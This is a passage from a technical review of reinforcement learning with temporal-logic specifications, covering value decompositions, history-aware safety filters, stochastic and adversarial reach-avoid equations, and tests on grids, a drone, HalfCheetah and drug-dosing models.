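| G((q₁ U r₁) ∧ … ∧ (q_N U r_N)) | visit the goals in a fixed order, again and again |
| A ∨ B | choose the formula with the higher value and follow its policy |
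| q ∧ A | follow the policy for A |

These rules can be applied repeatedly, so the class includes "eventually stay in q forever", goals in a fixed order, and choices between such tasks. Reach-reach and reach-always-avoid do not appear in the table, but the previous section's equivalences turn them into single untils. The same is true of any conjunction of one-off goals, recurring goals and a permanent safety condition, as long as each part contains only conditions on single states.

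For a patrol, the policy treats each trip to a goal as a separate until task with its own deadline. After each arrival, the remaining task is to visit the next goal and continue the patrol, so the policy needs the exact patrol values, not the discounted ones from the loop equation.

The rule for "or" needs a correction if another controller has been in charge, because So and colleagues choose between A and B using only the first state of the run. Suppose a robot may park forever at either of two docks, and the first has the higher value. If another controller has taken the robot down a one-way road to the second dock, a robot following the rule still heads for the first, even though it can reach only the second. The agent has to choose again, using the history so far, whenever its earlier choice is no longer the best.

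So and colleagues name two gaps in the class. The first is that it has no general rule for joining two formulas by "and". The formula F G p₁ ∧ G F p₂ doesn't have one of the permitted forms. It could mean "eventually stay in the yard forever, and keep returning to the dock". But it is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{F}\,\mathrm{G}\big(p_1\ \mathrm{U}\ (p_1\wedge p_2)\big),$$

which is in the class. The robot has to start, at some point, a patrol that stays in the yard and keeps visiting the dock there.

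The second gap concerns what can appear inside "always". So and colleagues give G(p₁ ∨ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)) as a formula that cannot be rewritten into the class, but it can be:

$$\mathrm{G}\big(p_1\vee \mathrm{F}(p_2\wedge \mathrm{F}p_3)\big)\equiv \mathrm{G}p_1\ \vee\ \mathrm{G}(\mathrm{F}p_2\wedge \mathrm{F}p_3)\ \vee\ \mathrm{F}\big(p_2\wedge \mathrm{F}p_3\wedge \mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{G}p_1\big).$$

The three parts cover the cases where "p₂ and later p₃" never happens, happens infinitely often, or happens for the last time at some step. The last part still joins two temporal terms with "and", but we can remove the "and" by separating the case where p₃ holds at once from the case where it holds later.

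The formula G(p₁ ∨ X p₂) can't be rewritten as one in the class. If p₁ means "no alarm" and p₂ means "braking", it requires the robot to brake one step after every alarm. The run "alarm, brake, alarm, brake, …" satisfies it, while "alarm, alarm, brake, alarm, alarm, brake, …" does not. After finitely many steps, at most one "always" condition from the table remains of any formula in the class. Those conditions contain no "next", so repeating a state can't change whether a run meets them. Any formula in the class that is true of the first run is therefore also true of a run that starts the same way but later repeats each alarm, which breaks the braking rule.

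An engineer can get around this particular gap by adding one bit to the state that records whether the alarm sounded at the previous step. The requirement then becomes "always" with a condition on a single state.

### Filtering another controller's actions

Safety filters usually protect only an avoid task, but So and colleagues extend them to whole specifications. When another controller proposes an action, their filter checks the action's Q value given the history. If the value is zero or higher, the specification can still be satisfied after the action, and the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter takes the action with the highest Q value.

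In the warehouse with two docks, the robot must visit both docks and never hit the wall. It can drive safely from dock A to dock B but not back.

| First move from the hall | Best safety score afterwards | Best score for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 |
| Drive to dock A | 1 | 1 |
| Drive to dock B | 1 | −1 |

A safety-only filter allows all three moves. The new filter blocks the drive to dock B, because the robot could never visit dock A safely afterwards. It allows the same drive once the robot has visited A, so it has to take the robot's history into account.

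So and colleagues prove that a specification attainable at the start remains attainable under this filter, whatever the other controller does. But the table shows that the filter allows endless waiting. A controller that always waits never visits either dock, yet the best attainable score stays at 1, so the filter never intervenes.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar filter for specifications that require the agent to keep returning to certain goals. It blocks actions that could trap the system in a loop that never visits one of the goals. Like the previous filter, it guarantees that a strategy for reaching the goals still exists, but not that the agent will follow it.

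Time limits solve the problem. Suppose the agent in the two-state example must reach state 1 within three steps, and another controller always chooses to stay in state 0.

| Steps left | Q value of staying | Q value of going to state 1 | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | allows staying |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | allows staying |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | sends the agent to state 1 |

A proof by So and colleagues shows that the filter guarantees the specification if every run whose value stays at or above zero satisfies it. This condition holds if the formula has no "until" or "eventually", or if each one has a time limit. The timer must keep counting down as the run proceeds. If the filter restarted "within three steps" at each state, the agent would always have three steps left, and the value of waiting would never fall.

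With a time limit, the filter may wait until the last possible moment to intervene. This gives the other controller as much freedom as possible, but leaves no spare time if the robot then moves more slowly than expected. A designer who doesn't want a time limit can permanently hand control to the optimal policy at some point, because that policy completes the task if that is still possible.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer another solution in *Follow the STARs*. Their filter takes a trained policy that chooses actions at random and shifts some of the probability towards actions that make progress. They write that earlier filters for trained policies mostly enforced only safety. "Eventually" is harder to enforce because a finite run that hasn't reached the goal doesn't prove that it never would if it continued.

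In the two-state example, suppose the filter limits the probability of staying to 0.9 at each step. The chance of staying for 100 steps is then at most about 0.003%, and the chance of staying forever is zero. A user can change how strongly the filter pushes the robot towards its goals while the robot is running, for example to send it to a charging station when its battery is low. However, the filter pushes the robot even when waiting would do no harm.

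### Tests on a grid and with a drone

So and colleagues first tested their filter on a grid with two agents. At each step, an agent could move one cell or stay where it was. The specification required the following:

- The agents enter the worksite within 60 steps, but only after collecting their gear.
- They eventually stay in the worksite forever, and keep going back and forth between the wood and the saw.
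- One agent collects a key before they pass through any doors.
- They never hit a wall and always stay exactly two units apart, to avoid both collisions and a loss of communication.

They solved the values exactly for the joint positions of both agents. Following the resulting policy, the agents did what the specification required.

In the filter test, the first agent had a different aim, which was to get coffee in one case and tea in the other, without hitting walls. The second agent still acted on the full specification. With the new filter, the agents satisfied the specification in both cases. With a filter that enforced only the last requirement in the list, they stayed safe but deadlocked and did not complete the task.

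In the second test, a Crazyflie drone had to reach a worksite within 50 steps, get a key before passing through doors, avoid obstacles, and keep visiting the wood and the saw. The controller being filtered tried only to reach the worksite. To plan the route, So and colleagues used a grid, and they sent the drone to the centre of one cell after another.

| Drone controller | Result |
|---|---|
| No filter | crashed |
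| Safety-only filter | stayed safe but got trapped |
| Filter for the whole specification | satisfied the specification |

The safety-only filter fails here because it blocks dangerous actions without any information about the rest of the task. If it blocks the controller's direct route, the controller may keep selecting the same forbidden move. The new filter can replace that move with one that keeps the whole task possible to complete, such as a detour to fetch the key.

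The theorem on time limits covers neither specification, because each sets a deadline only for reaching the worksite. That deadline forces the robots to do whatever must come before the worksite, but no deadline forces them to continue between the wood and the saw. Because So and colleagues show individual runs and give no success rates, their tests illustrate how the filter works but don't measure its reliability.

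Both tests also used exact values on a small grid. A larger robot would need learned values, and if one had the wrong sign, the filter could block a harmless action or allow one that makes the task impossible. Similarly, the policies that Sharpless, So and colleagues train with VDPPO may not be optimal, because the optimality proofs assume exact, undiscounted values, while VDPPO learns approximate, discounted ones.

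## Chance, opponents and oversized margins

The decomposition theorems assume that each action has one outcome. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, the same policy produces runs with different scores, and the learner has to combine those scores into a single objective. A large margin on a lucky run can then make up for a failure on another.

### Probability or average score

Compare two policies for the same task:

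| Policy | Scores | Expected score | Probability of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 or −1, with equal chance | 4.5 | 50% |
| Careful | 0.1 with chance 0.99, otherwise −1 | 0.089 | 99% |

The risky policy's expected score is about 50 times as high, although it fails every other time.

The probability of satisfaction is the natural objective if a run either meets a requirement or doesn't, and it doesn't depend on how the designer scales the margins. Aksaray and colleagues trained agents on both this probability and the expected margin, and wrote the two objectives in the same form. The probability of satisfying F φ is the expected maximum, over the run, of a number that is 1 when φ holds and 0 when it doesn't. For G φ, it is the expected minimum of that number.

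Expected robustness gives failed runs partial credit, which helps early in training. It also rewards slack, which can protect against simulator errors. The careful policy's 99% may come from a simulator, and if that simulator misplaces the edge of a hazard by 0.2, every run that scored 0.1 could fail.

In 2015, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* argued that the policy that maximizes robustness also achieves the highest probability of satisfaction. The table shows that this can't hold in general. The claim needs some extra condition to ensure that the policy with the highest average robustness is also the most likely to satisfy the specification.

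The two objectives can agree in practice. Wang and colleagues trained agents on the two delay-tolerant objectives described earlier, a probability and an expected worst score, and tested each policy on 1,000 simulated runs. They used the patrol task described earlier and a reach task, in which a robot had to get to a storage area on a 36-cell grid and stay there for two steps.

| Task | Objective | Satisfied | Satisfied despite delays | Mean score |
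|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | probability | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.994 |
| Reach | expected score | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.274 |
| Patrol | probability | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.043 |
| Patrol | expected score | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.079 |

The differences in success rate are small enough to be due to chance. In the reach task, maximising the expected score led the robot to the centre of the storage area, which raised the mean score by 28%. The centre was farther away but apparently not much riskier, so the agent could get a larger margin without losing much reliability. A task with a risky shortcut to a large margin would be a harder test.

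Wang and colleagues state that the reward they used for the second objective maximizes the expected worst score. For "eventually", their proof shows only that the reward gives a lower bound on that score, because a delay shifts the whole run but the reward picks the worst delay separately at each step. A policy that maximizes the lower bound may not maximize the expected worst score.

### Averaging at every step

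A third objective comes from a Bellman equation. At each step, the learner averages the values of the possible next states, then takes the maximum or minimum of that average and the current margin. The resulting value is easy to learn because it depends only on the current state, but it can differ from the expected score.

Suppose a robot's goal margins are 0, then −1, then either 1 or −1 with equal chance. The best margin is 1 on half of the runs and 0 on the other half, so the expected maximum is 0.5. The step-by-step calculation goes backwards:

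1. The final states have values 1 and −1, which average 0.
2. The middle state has value max(−1, 0) = 0.
3. The first state has value max(0, 0) = 0.

The average in the first line lets the bad outcome cancel the good one. On a real run, the bad outcome does not lower the score, because the robot has already secured a margin of 0. The calculation uses that 0 only after averaging, when the two outcomes have already been merged into one number.

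*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has this problem. It defines the Q function as the expected maximum of the discounted rewards, but its update takes the larger of the current reward and the discounted expected future value. The two are equal when the outcomes of actions are deterministic, but they differ in the example above.

*To the Max* (2024) solves the problem by giving the value function an extra input with information about past rewards. In the example, this input would be 0 at the middle state, the best margin so far. The value there is then the average of max(0, 1) and max(0, −1), which is 0.5, the correct value. The paper proves that its update is a contraction and so has a single fixed point. The drawback is that the learner must learn a value for every combination of state and past maximum.

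*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) distinguishes the expected maximum from the maximum of the expected rewards. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot passes through its goal at step 1 or step 2, with a margin of 1 in the goal and −1 elsewhere. The expected margin is 0 at both steps, so the maximum of the expected margins is 0, but the expected maximum is 1 because every run reaches the goal.

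For a fixed policy, recursive averaging never overstates the expected score of a reach task. For an avoid task, the error has the opposite sign, so a risky policy can look safer than it is. Reach-avoid uses both a maximum and a minimum, so its error can have either sign.

If every margin is 1 or −1, however, the undiscounted average is exact for all three tasks. In the reach-avoid equation, a hazard then has value −1 and a safe goal has value 1, whatever happens next. Every other state's value is the average of the next states' values, which works out to $2P-1$, where $P$ is the probability of success. The expected score is also $2P-1$, so the equation's value, the expected score and the probability of success all rank policies the same way.

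### The stochastic reach-avoid equation

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues use recursive averaging in DOHJ-PPO, their method for reach-always-avoid and reach-reach. For a policy π that picks its actions partly at random, the stochastic reach-avoid equation is

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min\big(q(s),\ \max(\tilde r(s),\,V^\pi(s'))\big)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $\tilde r$ is the new target margin. They train on the discounted version.

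They call its estimates conservative and prove that no random policy has a higher discounted value under this equation than the best deterministic policy. For any guess at the values of the next states, an average over actions can't exceed the result of the best action. This holds after every round of updates, so it also holds for the equation's solutions. A policy that always takes the best action reaches this upper limit. PPO can therefore explore at random and still search for the right optimum.

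The theorem compares a random policy with the best attainable value, not with that policy's own expected score. Suppose a robot stands at a dock with goal margin 0.5 and safety margin 1. Its policy then moves it into a hazard with margin −1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise keeps it at the dock.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value of the policy | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 | 0.8 |
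| New target margin | min(0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 |
| Expected reach-always-avoid score | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 | 0.35 |

The stochastic equation gives 0.5, the same value it would give if the robot never made a careless move, so the value doesn't reflect the 10% risk of a crash. This result is consistent with the theorem, because 0.5 doesn't exceed the optimum.

If a wet floor, rather than the policy, caused the slip, the reach-always-avoid theorem would no longer be exact. Its proof separates the goal margin on arrival from the best safety score afterwards. When the future is random, the minimum of a number and an average is at least as large as the average of the minimum. With the same numbers as before, the gap is 0.15.

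The rule for "or" errs in the other direction. Suppose a gust carries a drone to dock A or dock B with equal chance, and the margin is 1 for reaching the target dock and −1 for missing it. "Reach A" and "reach B" each have an expected score of 0, so the larger of the two is 0, but "reach A or reach B" has value 1 because the drone always reaches one dock. Sharpless, So and colleagues acknowledge that all their equivalences become inequalities under an expectation. Yes-or-no margins remove the error in the earlier dock example, where a goal margin of 1 gives the correct 0.8, but not in the drone example.

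### A test with noise

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when noise is high, so they tested it on the simulated HalfCheetah. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 to the robot's velocities and angular velocities, but not to its position, to avoid disrupting the simulated contact with the ground. They compared DOHJ-PPO with the three best baselines for each task and measured success on 256 runs.

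| Noise | Reach-always-avoid | Reach-reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | ahead of the best baseline | more than 30% ahead |
| 1 (moderate) | ahead of the best baseline | more than 15% ahead |
| 2 (high) | all methods equally poor | more than 30% ahead |

In reach-always-avoid, the gap in peak success was between 8% and 22% before all the methods failed. In reach-reach, the decomposed STL baseline came closest to DOHJ-PPO. It peaked sooner, but its peak was about half as high in three of the four settings, including the one without noise.

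High noise may hurt reach-always-avoid more because hitting an obstacle once makes the run a failure, whereas a robot that misses one of two goals can try again.

The test measured how often runs succeeded rather than the averaged value that the agent was trained on, so it is a fair check of whether the approximation is useful. But the curves again show only the best of three training runs, so they give little evidence of how reliably training works. The test also covers only one robot and one kind of noise. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues say that guarantees for random dynamics need more work.

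### Opponents instead of chance

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can plan for the worst case. This avoids averaging the scores, but it also ignores how likely each outcome is. The risky and careful policies both have a worst score of −1, so a worst-case objective ranks them equally.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the disturbance as the opponent. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert let it respond to all the controller's actions so far, but not to future ones.

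Some decompositions that are exact for a single player fail when there is an opponent. Without one, a controller can solve reach-reach, the task of visiting both A and B, by comparing "A then B" with "B then A" and choosing the better order. But if the opponent is wind, it might push a boat into either of two channels. The left channel passes island A and then island B, and the right passes them in reverse. The boat always visits both islands, but the wind can prevent either order. With margins of 1 and −1, both ordered tasks have value −1, while reach-reach has value 1. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert give a similar counterexample with moving targets.

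The joint target from the reach-reach theorem avoids this mistake because it doesn't fix the order in advance. Whichever island the boat reaches first, it can still reach the other from there, so both islands are part of the target. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert prove that this decomposition and the one for reach-always-avoid remain exact against a disturbance, in continuous time with a deadline.

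For reach-always-avoid, the harder half of the proof shows that the disturbance can hold the score down to the value in the theorem. The disturbance first plays against the reach-avoid task with the new target. If the goal margin rises to the avoid value, the disturbance switches to trying to cause a crash. It can then keep the safety score from exceeding that avoid value, which is also the new target margin at that moment. If the goal margin stays below the avoid value, the new target margin equals the goal margin, so no switch is needed. The disturbance decides when to switch using only what has already happened.

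*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* extends this to tasks in which the system reaches a goal under a constraint and then does something else. The value of the remaining task can still be part of the target margin, as long as delaying the first goal never makes the whole task easier.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose a robot must check in at a desk and then leave a building. A wet floor counts as a hazard only after check-in. The robot passes an early desk, and then an opponent pushes it one of two ways:

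- Over the wet floor, past a late desk, and out. The robot can count the late desk as its check-in, so the wet floor came before it and doesn't matter.
- Straight out, avoiding both the wet floor and the late desk. The robot can count the early desk.

Every run satisfies the task, but the decomposition gives the task a negative value. At the early desk, the opponent could still push the robot over the wet floor, so the robot isn't guaranteed to complete the rest of the task. The late desk would be a good target, but the opponent can keep the robot away from it. The decomposition requires a check-in from which success is already certain, whereas in the actual task we can decide afterwards which check-in counts.

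The condition holds for several goals in any order with a shared deadline and constraint, and for reach-always-avoid. It is also why the backward method for goals in a fixed order doesn't allow the constraints to become stricter. The same paper extends the result to such tasks combined with "and" and "or". Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert leave open which of the other single-player rules still hold. They also warn that a controller may switch between subtasks at the wrong time if its value functions are inaccurate, as learned ones often are.

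### Dosing a drug under uncertainty

In the drug-dosing model described earlier, the disturbance stands for uncertainty about the patient. It can make the drug move from the blood to the kidneys, or leave the kidneys, up to 50% faster or slower than expected. The maximum dose rate stays constant until time 6 and then falls to zero by time 8.

In simulation, the reach-avoid controller caused the delayed kidney toxicity described earlier, even when treatment stopped as soon as the patient reached the required exposure. The reach-always-avoid controller achieved that exposure without causing the toxicity.

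The second model has a reach-reach task. Two proteins in a cell bind to each other and become inactive, and the concentration of each free protein must exceed a threshold at some time. A controller designed to raise both concentrations at once failed, while the reach-reach controller succeeded by coordinating the proteins' production over time.

These are small simulations with continuous dosing, so a doctor would still have to turn the result into a schedule of separate doses.

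### When a larger margin is not better

A high score can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted, even without randomness or an opponent. Sharpless, So and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches its target and then moves far away to increase its safety margin.

Suppose a robot must eventually reach a shelf one metre from a wall (F r) and always avoid the wall (G q), so the task is F r ∧ G q. Retreating after it reaches the shelf can't raise the run's robustness, because the minimum safety margin already includes the moment at the shelf. But in the proofs by Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, the policy for staying safe moves to the next state with the highest avoid value. That value is higher farther from the wall, so the robot leaves the shelf for the emptiest part of the room. A score that averages safety margins would reward this retreat directly.

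The robot has still satisfied the formula. If it was supposed to wait at the shelf, the formula should have required that, for instance with F G r. But a designer may not think of every requirement, and large margins reward the agent for exploiting the omission.

Sharpless, So and colleagues reply that their theory works with any margins with the right sign, so a designer can, for example, multiply the goal margin by 10. Suppose a robot can stop at the edge of its goal, with margin 0.1, or go deeper, with margin 0.4, and its worst safety margin is 0.5 either way. Going deeper raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4. After the rescaling, the goal margins are 1 and 4 and both scores are 0.5, so the score no longer favors going deeper.

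With certain outcomes, applying the same increasing function to all the margins of a formula without negation never changes which run is better. With random outcomes, it can change the choice of policy:

| Margins | Risky policy, expected score | Careful policy, expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 0.089 |
| Capped at 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.089 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | 0.98 |

Yes-or-no margins remove the incentive to collect extra margin and make the expected score a measure of reliability. But like any yes-or-no reward, they provide a weak learning signal, because the agent gets no partial credit before its first success. For tasks that the agent rarely completes, Sharpless, So and colleagues therefore switched to nearly yes-or-no margins that still vary with distance.

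Capping only positive scores is a reasonable compromise, because the agent still gets guidance until it succeeds. However, the expected score still isn't a probability of success. Suppose the cap is 0.1 and every success reaches it. A policy that fails half the time by 0.01 then averages 0.045, while one that fails a tenth of the time by 1 averages −0.01. Maximizing the expected score selects the policy that fails five times as often, which is sensible only if the size of a failure matters that much.

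Another option is to stop maximizing the margin once the task is done. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* points out that any policy whose value has the right sign already solves the reach-avoid task, so the agent is free to choose one that reduces costs. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this idea to random environments by requiring a minimum probability of success. It introduces a reach-avoid probability certificate and Bellman-style conditions that guarantee a certificate at the required level. In experiments, the resulting algorithm, RAPCPO, had lower costs and fewer failures than existing methods. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a policy can be reliable enough without meeting them.
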